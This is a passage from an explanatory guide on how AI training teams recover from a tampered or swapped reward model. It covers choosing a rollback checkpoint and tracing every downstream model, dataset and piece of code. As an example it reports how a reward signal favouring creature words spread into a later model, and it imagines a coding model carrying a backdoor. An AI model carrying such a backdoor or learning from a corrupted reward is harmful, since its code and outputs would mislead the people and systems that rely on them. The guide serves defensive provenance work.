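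| Nobody can vouch for the reward model at launch or in earlier runs that used it | An older model | 9,000, plus the affected earlier training |

The team should return to the last checkpoint before the earliest possible date of the change, even if a later date is more likely. In the second case, suppose the evidence suggests an 80% chance that the change came after step 6,000. Returning to step 6,000 instead of 4,000 would save 2,000 steps of training but leave a 20% chance of keeping a tampered policy. That risk might be acceptable for an experiment the team will delete, but not for a model it plans to release or use to train others.

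### Tracing models and data

Rolling back one run doesn't repair models that have already learned from it. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the goblin-favouring reward signal from training and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the goblin references, and its supervised fine-tuning data included many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's staff immediately noticed the model's habit of mentioning these creatures when they tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit.

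The case also shows why a team has to search beyond the tasks where the bad reward applied. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the others. Yet OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

For the run with the swapped reward model, the team needs to find every model that started from one of the six affected checkpoints or was trained to imitate one. It also needs to find any fine-tuning or preference data that includes those checkpoints' answers, and any scores or code they produced for other projects. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company discovering, nine months after release, that its coding model has a backdoor, which makes every system updated with the model's code during those months suspect. If the company had recorded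 which model wrote which code, it would have far less to replace.

OpenAI could filter its data by content because it knew which words to look for, though it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A policy trained on a tampered reward may learn something that nobody knows how to search for. In that case, the team should use its provenance records to remove everything the policy produced after step 6,200, including answers that look harmless.
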